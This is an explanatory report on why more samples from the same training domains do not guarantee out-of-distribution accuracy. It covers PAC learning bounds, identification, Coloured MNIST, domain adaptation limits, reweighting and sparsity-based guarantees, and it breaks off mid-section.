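# Sample complexity and domain shift: why more data from the same domains does not secure out-of-distribution robustness

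## What are samples, domains and distribution shift?

Machine learning builds a predictor, or model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules. Those examples can be inadequate because there are too few from each source or because they come from too few sources. Classical learning theory deals with the first problem, where the remedy is to collect more examples or find a learner that needs fewer. The second belongs to a newer field, domain generalisation, which studies how models perform on sources that supplied none of their training data. A recurring argument in this field is that a model with unlimited data from its training sources can still err on a new source, because its error there depends on something other than the amount of data.

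Hospitals face both shortages. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) name data scarcity and data mismatch as two of the main obstacles to the clinical use of methods that perform well in the laboratory.

### A tumour detector and five hospitals

Pathologists examine stained slices of lymph node under a microscope to find out whether breast cancer has spread. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under conditions that differ from those in training, includes one made from such slides. It contains 455,954 small square patches of tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to identify which patches contain tumour.

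A *sample* is one patch with its label. Each hospital is a *domain*, a source of data with its own probability distribution. The distribution describes how likely a patch with a given look is to turn up at that hospital and how likely such a patch is to be tumour. The patches in the hospital's archive are draws from this distribution. E is the number of training domains, and n is the number of samples from each. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on.

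*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on unfamiliar data, reports the split. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, so E is 3 and n averages about 100,800. Another 33,560 patches from the same hospitals measure *in-distribution (ID) error*, the error on fresh samples from the training domains. A further 85,054 patches, from a hospital outside the training set, measure *out-of-distribution (OOD) error*, the error on samples from other domains.

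All 302,436 training patches come from 30 slides, ten from each of the three hospitals. Patches from the same slide share a patient, a staining and a scan, so the training set has far fewer than 302,436 independent samples. The ID test patches come from the same 30 slides, so ID error in this dataset measures error on new patches from slides already used in training. It probably underestimates the error on new patients, even at the same hospitals.

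The default training method is *empirical risk minimisation (ERM)*. It pools the patches from all three hospitals and picks, from a fixed set of candidate rules (the hypothesis class), the one with the lowest average error on the pool. A neural network architecture defines such a class, with one rule for each setting of the weights. Plain ERM does not use information about which hospital each patch came from.

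Terminology varies across the literature. In this report, a "sample" is one example, but statisticians often use the word for a whole batch of draws. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) use "task" for what others call a domain or an environment in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*.

### What classical learning theory guarantees

The standard framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives independent samples from a single distribution, D, and outputs a rule. The aim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of further draws from D. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines *sample complexity* as the smallest number of samples with which some learner can meet that aim.

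That number depends on how flexible the hypothesis class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules of the form "call the patch tumour if it is darker than some cut-off" has VC dimension 1. A suitable cut-off can give any single patch either label, but with two patches of different darkness, no cut-off labels the lighter one tumour and the darker one healthy. More flexible classes can have VC dimensions in the millions.

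Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the classic bound, which Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Suppose the class has VC dimension d and contains a rule that labels everything correctly. Then there is a constant C such that, given

m ≥ C · (d/ε) · log(1/(δε))

samples in total, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class that fits all of them has error at most ε on D. The requirement grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the tolerated error rises.

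Usually no rule in the class is perfect, so the aim is to come within ε of the best rule's error, which takes more samples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the number of samples needed as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to constants, and ERM attains this rate. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the leading term is 10,000 samples when a perfect rule exists and 1,000,000 when none does. Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

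Sample complexity is a property of the problem, while *sample efficiency* describes how few training samples a particular learner needs to reach a given ID error. Ben-David and colleagues note that when a perfect rule exists, ERM can need an extra factor of about log(1/ε) in the part of the sample requirement that depends on d, and that more sophisticated learners avoid this factor. A learner can therefore be more sample-efficient than ERM on the same problem, which means it reaches low ID error with fewer samples.

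The numbers in these bounds are of little use for modern neural networks. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the VC dimension is typically far too large, and the training set far too small, for the theorems to explain how well these networks perform. The general lesson still applies: ID error falls towards the lowest the class allows as samples accumulate.

All of this holds for any D, so the theory applies widely, but the test cases must also come from D. Aaronson and colleagues compare this to an exam that sets only the types of problem covered in class. For the tumour detector, D is the mixture of the three training hospitals. The guarantee therefore covers more patches from those three but not patches from a fourth, where a rule that fits the training hospitals perfectly may still be wrong.

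### Drawing domains, then samples

To reason about the fourth hospital, a theory needs some link between it and the other three. The usual link is *two-stage sampling*, which Blanchard and colleagues credit to Jonathan Baxter's work of 1997 and 2000. It assumes a distribution μ over domains, called a meta-distribution. E hospitals are drawn independently from μ, then n samples are drawn independently from each. The new hospital is one more draw from μ. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of intensive-care prediction, similarly assumes that each hospital's records come from their own distribution, one of a large set of possible distributions. It requires the model to suit any distribution in the set, because nobody knows in advance what the next hospital will look like.

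OOD error is then the error rate in a hospital drawn from μ, averaged over the draw. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, observe that an average error of 0.25 could mean no errors in three quarters of domains and nothing but errors in the remaining quarter. They instead measure the share of domains where error exceeds a chosen threshold. That seems more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the detector.

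The tumour dataset contains over 300,000 patches from only three hospitals, so it has only three draws from μ. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple argument for a guarantee that depends on the number of hospitals, E. If we keep only one patch per hospital, the E patches are independent draws from the grand mixture of all hospitals, seen and unseen. The classical guarantee then applies to that mixture, with E as the number of samples. This would be a good result with thousands of hospitals, but it is useless with three. Garg and colleagues find it unsatisfying because they would hope that more patches from each hospital also reduce the error.

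At the other extreme, suppose every hospital has the same distribution. The two stages then reduce to one, as in ordinary PAC learning, and each of the nE patches counts as a full sample. Real hospitals lie somewhere in between, and the dispute is over how far extra samples can replace missing domains. Dwork and colleagues use the term *domain sample complexity* for the number of domains a learner needs, however many samples each supplies.

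Two-stage sampling still assumes that training and test data come from one distribution, but the assumption now applies to hospitals rather than patches. If all the training hospitals are large teaching hospitals and the detector is used in rural clinics, the clinics are not drawn from the μ that produced the training set, so guarantees of this kind no longer apply either.

### Three ways a new hospital can differ

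A domain's distribution consists of P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each label is given the input. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates changes in P(y|x) from changes in P(x), then divides changes in P(x) by whether the training data covered the inputs. This second distinction matters a good deal for questions about sample size.

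Distribution shift can mean that the same kinds of inputs appear in different proportions. Suppose the new hospital treats a larger share of older patients than the training hospitals did. If the detector is less accurate on tissue from older patients, its average error rises, even though no individual patch is harder to classify. A common fix is to give the under-represented patches more weight in training.

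**Some inputs are unlike any in the training set**, as when the new hospital stains its slides a new shade. This is a concern for the tumour data because earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues suggests that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in similar datasets. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from brain scans taken on a research-grade 3-tesla scanner and then has to read scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. They add that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. In practice there is no sharp line between rare and unseen inputs, and Cai and colleagues treat the two together. The review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the standard term *covariate shift* for any change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, whether or not the inputs are new.

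**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label. Two hospitals can label the same image differently because their grading policies differ, or because senior radiologists do the work in one and trainees in the other. A model that has learned the training hospitals' labels perfectly will then be wrong at a new hospital wherever the labels differ. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real shifts.

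Some real changes affect both P(x) and P(y|x). If the new hospital has more cancer patients, tumour patches become more common, which changes P(x), and an ambiguous patch becomes more likely to be tumour, which changes P(y|x).

Cai and colleagues turn the split into a sum. Let P now stand for the training distribution and Q for the new one. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected error on input x under the training labels, and R_Q(x) the same under the new labels. Let S be a distribution over inputs that are common in both places. The rise in error from P to Q is then exactly

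[mean of R_P over S − mean of R_P over P] + [mean of R_Q − R_P over S] + [mean of R_Q over Q − mean of R_Q over S].

The first bracket measures the effect of familiar inputs appearing in new proportions, the second a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and the third inputs that were rare or absent in training. In the worked example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts employment correctly 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Accuracy might be lower in Maryland because it has more people of the kinds the model already found hard, because people with the same demographics have different odds of holding a job, or because some groups barely exist in West Virginia. More records from West Virginia could plausibly help with the hard cases, but the model cannot learn from them how Maryland's labour market differs.

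### The strong claim and the weak claim

People often conflate two versions of the argument against relying on more samples (larger n) from a fixed set of training domains.

In the **strong form** of the claim, adding samples from the same domains does not change OOD error. However many patches we add from each training hospital, the detector does not improve at a new hospital. This is hard to believe if it is meant to hold from n = 1, since a detector trained on one patch per hospital will perform badly everywhere and still has plenty to learn that applies at every hospital. The claim is more plausible if it is limited to cases where ID error is already low.

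In the **weak form** of the claim, OOD error falls as n grows, but only to a floor. The *error floor* is the OOD error that remains when n goes to infinity with the training domains unchanged. Some floor is expected, because some patches are ambiguous to any observer, and ID error has a floor too. The weak form matters only if the OOD floor is clearly above the error that some rule in the class could achieve across all hospitals.

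A bound by Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, has the shape of the weak form. Simplified, it reads

excess OOD error ≤ a/√(En) + b/n + shift,

where a depends on the range of the loss and the confidence required, b grows with the VC dimension (and, slowly, with n), and the shift term measures the average distance between training and test domains. Unlimited samples remove everything except the shift term. Unlimited domains with n held fixed leave b/n standing, so a few samples per domain are not enough either.

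The bound is weaker evidence than it looks because it only limits how large the error can be, and the error could keep falling after the bound stops. Zheng offers no experiments. The proof also assumes that the single rule ERM picks for the pooled data does at least as well, on average, as a separate best rule for each domain, but the separate rules would do better unless one rule is best in every domain. Fixing the proof would require adding a term for disagreement among the training domains. More samples would not shrink that term, so the bound should keep its general shape.

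The following sections test both forms. An experiment can distinguish them by keeping the same hospitals, increasing n and plotting OOD error. A flat line favours the strong form, a curve that drops and then levels off well above the achievable error favours the weak form, and a curve that keeps falling to that error counts against both. But n is always finite, and over a limited range a slow decline can look much like levelling off.

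## Why can unlimited data from the training domains leave the wrong rule in place?

Suppose a learner had so many patches from the three training hospitals that it could determine their distributions exactly, including how often each kind of patch occurs and how often it is tumour. More patches from those hospitals would add no information. Suppose also that two rules give the same answer on every patch that can occur at those hospitals, but different answers on some patches at a fourth. The three distributions don't favour either rule, so no number of samples from them can distinguish the two.

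### Identification and estimation

Economists call this an *identification* problem, which means inferring what we want to know from the distribution behind the data. More data reduces errors in *estimation*, which means inferring that distribution from a finite sample, but it doesn't help with identification.

Tjalling Koopmans set out the distinction in the late 1940s for models of markets. In a wheat market, for example, each year's recorded price and quantity mark the point where that year's supply and demand curves crossed. If both curves move from year to year, many different pairs of curves could produce the same set of points. Another century of records would add more points without showing how steep the demand curve is. To find that out, an economist needs an outside assumption, for instance that rainfall moves supply but not demand. Charles Manski, writing on the social sciences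 in the 1990s, proposed asking first what unlimited observations would establish, and then how close a finite sample comes.

The PAC bounds cover only estimation from finite samples. ID error depends only on the rule and the training distribution D, so a learner that knew D could calculate it exactly. OOD error also depends on the new hospital's distribution, which D may not determine.

### Grue and the red pixel

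The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this problem in 1946. As Aaronson and colleagues retell it, an object is *grue* if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald anyone has examined so far was green, which is also consistent with being grue. The two descriptions differ only from 2030 onwards, so examining more emeralds before then cannot show which one is right.

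Goodman argued that grue seems more contrived than green only because of the words we grew up with. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue until 2030, green thereafter) would find green contrived, since they could only describe it as grue until 2030 and bleen after that.

Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a neural network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. The top-left pixel is red in every training photo, but the network is then given a photo in which that pixel is yellow. One possible rule labels each photo by the animal in it. Another does the same when the pixel is red but gives the opposite label when it is yellow, so it mislabels every photo with a yellow pixel. Both rules fit all the training photos, and a network can represent either about equally easily. A million more photos with a red pixel would fit both rules equally well.

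Nobody seriously expects a real network to fail this way, so something must lead it to the sensible rule. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that this must be the learner's preference among rules that fit the data equally well. They propose a preference for *sparse* rules, which depend on few features of the input. The sensible rule is sparser because it uses one feature (the animal), while the other uses two (the animal and the pixel).

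Preferring sparse rules works for the pixel, but it cannot break every tie. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) discuss a classifier that has to tell cows from camels when most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. If the pattern had no exceptions, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background would fit the training data equally well, and each would depend on one feature. A preference for simplicity could easily pick the background, since, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, a large green texture is often easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

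### Coloured MNIST

When the right and wrong rules fit the training domains equally well, ERM can still select the right one, but it won't if the wrong one fits better.

The standard demonstration is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They built each example in four steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
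2. Flip that label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label with a probability that depends on the domain: 80% in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red or green accordingly.

The digit's shape is an *invariant feature*, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every domain. Colour is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training domains but not in every other domain. The construction determines the accuracy of a rule that uses only one of these features.

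| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Training domains pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

No combination of shape and colour predicts the training labels better than colour alone. In 10,000 images drawn equally from the training domains, shape and colour both point to the correct label in 6,375 on average, and both point to the wrong one in 375. They conflict in the other 3,250, where colour is right 2,125 times and shape 1,125 times. The best rule for the training domains is therefore to follow colour every time. With infinite data and a flexible enough class of rules, ERM learns this rule, which scores 85% on fresh samples from the training domains and 10% in the test domain. The shape rule would have scored 75% in both, but ERM does not select it because its training accuracy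 is ten points lower.

More samples make the learner more likely to choose the colour rule. Suppose it considers only these two rules and picks the one that makes fewer mistakes on images from the pooled training domains. With 10 images, the shape rule makes fewer mistakes about 20% of the time, by luck. With 100 images the chance is about 3%, and with 1,000 it is below one in a million. In this toy problem, extra data makes performance in the test domain worse, because a learner with few samples sometimes picks the shape rule.

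A model's confidence in its answers does not reveal the problem either. When shape and colour agree, the correct training label matches them 94% of the time (6,375 out of 6,750), so a model with unlimited data gives its answers a probability of 94%. In the test domain, those same answers are right 25% of the time.

When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small neural network with ERM, it scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. No rule can average more than 85% on fresh training-domain images, so the network must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Otherwise, it came close to the pure colour rule, which would have scored 10% in the test domain. A network given the images without colour scored 73.0% there.

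Whether colour is the wrong rule depends on the new domain. If colour matches the label with probability c, the colour rule is right with probability c, and it beats the shape rule whenever c is above 75%. It would therefore also do better in a third domain that resembled the first two. The experimenters chose c = 10% for the test domain, and nothing in the training domains implies that value. Nor does anything in them show that the best rule in the test domain is to predict the opposite label from the one the colour indicates, which is right 90% of the time.

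The training data do, however, contain evidence that colour is unstable. With enough samples from each domain, comparing the domains shows that the reliability of colour varies (90% against 80%) while that of shape does not. ERM discards this evidence by pooling the domains, whereas other methods try to use it. This adds to the other problem in Coloured MNIST, which is that the training distributions do not determine how reliable colour will be in a new domain.

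Something similar happens with real data. DeGrave and colleagues found that models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on signs of where the image came from instead of on the lungs (cited in Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*).

### When does ERM stay biased with unlimited data?

A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues allows an exact answer. The learner has to predict a number Y from two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The data arise as

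Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1,

where X₁ has mean zero and variance σ² as well. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of it. The value of σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The relation Y = X₁ + noise holds in every domain, while the mechanism behind X₂ can change.

With unlimited data from a single domain, least squares gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). Pooling the two domains equally has the same effect as setting σ² to 15, so the weights converge to 1/16 and 15/16. ERM relies heavily on X₂ because doing so lowers the mean squared error in training to about 0.94, compared with 15 for the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone. But if X₂ is stuck at zero in a new domain, perhaps because of a broken sensor, the fitted rule predicts X₁/16. When σ² is 15, its mean squared error there is about 28, compared with 15 for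 the rule that uses X₁ alone. More samples from the training domains would only make the estimates of the same weights more precise.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general version for data that follow linear or polynomial equations. The label is a function of some causal features plus noise, and the input mixes the causal features with others. ERM remains biased, even with infinite data, when those other features carry information about the noise. This can happen when a feature is an effect of the label, as with X₂ (the *anti-causal* case), or when something else influences both the feature and the label (the *confounded* case). They also prove that ERM converges to the right rule under covariate shift, where P(y|x) is the same across domains, provided that the hypothesis class contains the right rule and every kind of input is possible in every domain.

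They tested this with variants of Coloured MNIST. The original is anti-causal, because the final label determines the colour. In the confounded variant, the random event that flips the label also influences the colour. In the covariate-shift variant, no labels are flipped, and they create the link between label and colour by choosing which coloured images to keep. Each dataset has two training domains and a third for testing. The table gives ERM's error in the test domain.

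| Training images in total | Covariate shift | Anti-causal | Confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| 5,000 | 23.9% | 75.2% | 67.9% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 72.0% | 67.6% |

In both the covariate-shift and anti-causal datasets, colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. But the covariate-shift dataset has no flipped labels, so shape predicts the label perfectly, colour adds no information, and a learner with enough images stops using it. With unlimited data, a spurious correlation therefore misleads ERM only if the spurious feature carries information about the label that the invariant features lack.

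In the anti-causal and confounded variants, classifying by shape alone would give 25% error, and ERM never comes close to that. The confounded column is essentially flat, as the strong form of the claim predicts. However, neither column shows ERM converging to its theoretical limit. The rule that best fits the pooled training data has 90% error in the test domain in both variants, well above the measured errors. One likely reason is that Ahuja and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data, enough for a network to memorise many flipped labels instead of learning the best general rule.

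A bias that persists with unlimited data can still be small. Ahuja and colleagues also ran regression experiments and measured the squared distance between ERM's weights and the correct ones. In the anti-causal case, the distance fell from 1.57 with 50 samples to 0.90 with 200, then changed little, reaching 0.77 with 2,000. In the confounded case, it fell from 1.48 to 0.07 because the permanent bias in that set-up was small. The theorem establishes that some bias remains, but its size depends on how much the spurious features add and how much they change.

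For the tumour detector, much depends on where the labels come from. If a pathologist labels each patch by looking at it, the image contains all the information behind the label, and the problem resembles the covariate-shift variant. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient. The X-ray may not fully determine the biopsy result, so a clue such as the type of scanner could improve predictions in training.

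### Does it help to see the new domain without its labels?

A hospital that wants to use the detector could supply some of its own slides. Labelling them takes a pathologist's time, but unlabelled slides are easy to get. *Domain adaptation* studies learners that have labelled samples from a training domain and, often, unlabelled samples from the new one.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might let a learner trained in one domain succeed in another. These are that the two domains have similar input distributions, that some rule in the hypothesis class has low error in both, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same (covariate shift). They prove that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the other two cannot guarantee success for any learner that has no labels from the new domain.

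Covariate shift and a good shared rule are not enough, as a simple case shows. Suppose all the training patches are purple, the new hospital's patches are all pink, and dark purple patches are tumour. In one possible world dark pink patches are tumour too, and in another light pink ones are instead. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because each kind of patch has a fixed label wherever it appears. Each world also has a rule that labels every patch correctly, and the class can contain both rules. But the labelled purple patches and the unlabelled pink ones are the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot use them to tell the worlds apart. Any label it gives a pink patch is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on pink patches in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one world it mislabels at least half of the new hospital's patches.

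The same theorems cast doubt on the common remedy of giving more weight to training samples that resemble the new domain's inputs. Reweighting can greatly improve the result for one task and badly damage it for another that looks identical to the learner.

These are worst-case results. They show that no learner can solve some tasks, not that a typical pair of hospitals presents such a task. Even a solvable task may require many samples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner make very strong assumptions about how the two domains relate, and still find that the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings they study, more data helps if it comes from the new domain, and most of the required samples can be unlabelled ones from that domain.

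### From unlimited data to sample efficiency

The argument about infinite data also applies to a learner that is more sample-efficient than ERM. If both learners converge to the same rule as n grows, their OOD errors converge to that rule's OOD error. The more efficient learner only needs fewer samples to get close to it.

In a set of course notes, Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states a bound from earlier work by Ben-David and others that separates the part efficiency can affect from the rest. For a learner with N samples from one training distribution and a class of VC dimension d, it reads

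error in the new domain ≤ lowest error achievable there + 2C√(d/N) + 2 × (difference in labels) + 2 × (difference in inputs),

where C is a constant. The difference in labels is the average gap between the two domains' values of P(y|x). The difference in inputs is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of inputs. Only the term with N in it shrinks as samples accumulate, and a more efficient learner can at best make it shrink faster.

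Like Zheng's bound, this one does not prove that a floor exists. It is uninformative for Coloured MNIST because, with the pooled training domains as the source, the two difference terms add up to about 2.1, and no error rate can exceed 1. The direct calculation shows the floor in that case, because a learner that converges to the colour rule ends with 90% error in the test domain, however quickly it converges.

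Greater data efficiency can even hurt OOD performance before the learner reaches that limit. Suppose the learner that chooses between shape and colour by counting mistakes is improved so that it extracts as much from 10 images as the original does from 100. With 10 images, its chance of choosing shape drops from about 20% to about 3%. In the covariate-shift variant, however, the limit is the right rule, so a more efficient learner would reach low OOD error with fewer images.

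All of this assumes that the two learners converge to the same rule as the training data grow. They will if both minimise training error over the same class and a single rule in that class has the lowest error. If several rules tie, the learners can reach the same ID error with different rules. A learner often gains its efficiency from built-in assumptions about which rules are plausible. Those assumptions can also break ties, so an efficient learner may converge to a different rule from ERM, and that rule may do better or worse out of distribution.

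## When are samples from the training domains enough?

Under some conditions, both forms of the claim are false because more samples from the training domains bring OOD error down to any target. The covariate-shift variant of Coloured MNIST seems to be such a case, since ERM's error in the test domain kept falling as the training set grew. This can happen when the correct label for a given input stays the same across domains and one of two other conditions holds. Either the training data include every kind of input found in the new domain, even if some are rare, or the rule depends on so few features that changes in the rest of the input don't matter.

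### Rare in training, common in use

Suppose a camera system detects pedestrians, and night images make up 1% of its training data but 50% of the images it processes in use. A model that gets every night image wrong and every day image right has an ID error of 1% and an OOD error of 50%. Night images are fifty times as common in use as in training, so to be sure of an OOD error below 1% we need an ID error below 0.02%.

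Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain Adaptation*, investigated whether a larger sample from a different distribution can replace a sample from the one that matters. They defined a *weight ratio*, which Aaronson and colleagues use in this form:

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of (probability in training) / (probability in use), over all events with probability at least ε in use.

For the event "night image", the ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If night images look the same in both places, and so do day images, no event has a lower ratio, so ρ is 0.02.

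Aaronson and colleagues prove that, if some rule in the class labels every input correctly,

m ≥ C · d/(ρε) · log(1/(δρε))

training samples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits them all has OOD error at most ε. The proof takes one step beyond the classical one. If a rule errs on at least a fraction ε of inputs in use, those inputs form an event with probability at least ρε in training. The classical bound, with ρε in place of ε, then gives enough samples to expose every such rule.

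The required sample size grows mainly because of the factor 1/ρ, which is 50 here. A sample of 10,000 images from the place of use would include about 5,000 night images, and it takes 500,000 training images to collect as many. The logarithm raises the full multiple to about 75 for ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

Now suppose that 0.5% of the images in use show unlit roads, which never appear in training. For ε = 1%, the worst event combines the unlit roads with an equal share of other night images, so ρ drops to about 0.01 and the number of samples needed roughly doubles. For ε = 0.5% or less, ρ is zero and there is no guarantee. In general, even unlimited samples from the training domains cannot guarantee an OOD error below the share of inputs in use that are of kinds absent from training. That share is 100% for a hospital that stains all its slides a new shade.

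Overlap between inputs is enough only if the assumption about labels also holds. In the original Coloured MNIST, shape and colour conflict in 32.5% of pooled training images and 70% of test images. The ratio of the training rate to the test rate is 0.46, so the theorem would require only about twice the usual data. But ERM converges to the colour rule, because the labels are noisy and their relation to colour changes.

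Aaronson and colleagues' version for noisy labels is much weaker. It bounds OOD error by (a + b)/ρ + ε, where a is the lowest training error in the class and b is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule achieves. The number of samples now grows as 1/(ρε)². If the best rule for the camera system errs on 1% of images in each place, the bound is at least 3%/0.02, or 150%, which is useless. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but ERM can still fail badly when no rule in the class is perfect. It will accept errors on every night image if this removes slightly more than one percentage point of training error by day.

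### What does reweighting cost?

If the class contains the true relation between inputs and labels, ERM does not face that trade-off. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the example of linear regression where outcomes in both domains come from the same coefficients plus noise. The true coefficients give the best prediction at every input, so they are best for any distribution of inputs. As n grows, the least-squares estimates approach them, and the excess error in the new domain shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Tian credits *Improving Predictive Inference Under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (Shimodaira, 2000) with the first analysis of this.

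When the class is too simple to contain the true relation, the best available rule depends on which inputs are common. ERM finds the best rule for the training mixture, which may not be the best rule in use. Shimodaira corrected for this by weighting each training sample by the probability of its input in use divided by its probability in training. According to *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025), he proved that the weighted estimates converge to the right answer as samples accumulate.

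In the camera example, each night image gets a weight of 50 and each day image a weight of about 0.5. The weights correct the average but also make it noisy, since a few images carry much of the total weight. Statisticians often measure this loss of precision by an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 100,000 training images, of which 1,000 show night scenes, it is about 4,000. Reweighting increases the influence of the 1,000 night images but adds no new ones. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues call the sample sizes that such methods need "very unrealistic".

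They also question how strong the covariate shift assumption is. In one example, the training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny step between 0 and 1, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even multiples, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because every point has a fixed label. The two sets of inputs are nearly indistinguishable to a learner that uses cut-offs, and for each domain there is a cut-off that labels every point correctly. But the cut-off that does best on the training domain gets almost every test point wrong. Giving each missing point a very small probability in the other domain would create overlap without changing the outcome much. The example is contrived, but a similar problem arises in practice when there are far more possible inputs than samples, because the same input almost never turns up in both domains. Assuming that its label would be the same then hardly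 constrains what the learner observes.

### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may be zero in most of the cases people care about. A single pixel that is always red in training and always yellow in use makes ρ zero, even if the pixel has nothing to do with the label. Their second theorem therefore requires overlap only on the features that matter.

Suppose each input has p features, and the true rule uses at most k of them. The learner doesn't know which ones, but it considers only rules that use at most k. Let d be the VC dimension of the class once the k features are fixed. The argument has four steps:

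1. There are at most p^k ways to choose the features. Allowing all of them raises the VC dimension to at most 4d + 10k ln p.
2. By the classical bound, about (d + k log p)/ε samples are enough, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With high probability, every rule under consideration that fits them all has ID error at most ε.
3. Whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. There are at most 2k of these.
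4. If those features have the same joint distribution in the new domain, the two rules disagree equally often there. The OOD error is therefore also at most ε, however much the other features change.

The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of features p. With k = 3, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term k log p. The guarantee also covers every test distribution that satisfies the condition, so the learner needs no data from any of them.

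Aaronson and colleagues use a simplified version of the red-pixel example to show why the learned rule's features have to match as well as the true rule's. Two features take the values 0 and 1, the true rule is "answer x₁", and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "answer x₁ XOR x₂", which reverses the answer when x₂ is 1, also fits the training data. If x₂ is 1 throughout testing, this rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed. A learner allowed two features might choose this rule, and the theorem would then give no guarantee for a domain where x₂ has changed.

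This limits what the theorem achieves in the cows and camels example, where a rule that uses only the animal can tie with one that uses only the background. The guarantee is valid for either rule, but for the background rule it covers only domains where animals and backgrounds still go together. Sparsity reduces the number of features that have to stay the same, but it does not ensure that the learner picks stable ones.

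A combined theorem allows partial overlap, with ρ calculated only on the features that the two rules use. If both rules for detecting pedestrians relied on a heat sensor whose readings had the same distribution in training and in use, ρ would be 1, and the shortage of night images would do no harm. For images, a single pixel is rarely a meaningful feature, so Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the raw inputs. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to the number of raw inputs instead of its logarithm.

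They also ran a small experiment with US census data from 2024. They trained a logistic regression on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. A penalty on the size of the coefficients controlled how many of the 711 input columns the model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income groups.

| Columns used (average) | New Californians | Texans |
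|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rises from 102 to 702, accuracy in California hardly changes, while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. All these models were trained on the same number of samples, and testing only on Californian data would not have revealed the difference. Part of the drop may come from how the experimenters prepared the data, because any category found only in California became a column of zeros for Texas. The experimenters present the result as an association between sparsity and OOD performance, not as a test of the theorem.

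### How much is a training sample worth in a new domain?

The weight ratio doesn't account for similar inputs often having similar labels. Suppose the training inputs fill a square and the test inputs all lie on a line across it. A random training point almost never lands exactly on the line, so ρ is zero. But many training points land close to the line, and they are informative about the labels on it if labels vary smoothly.

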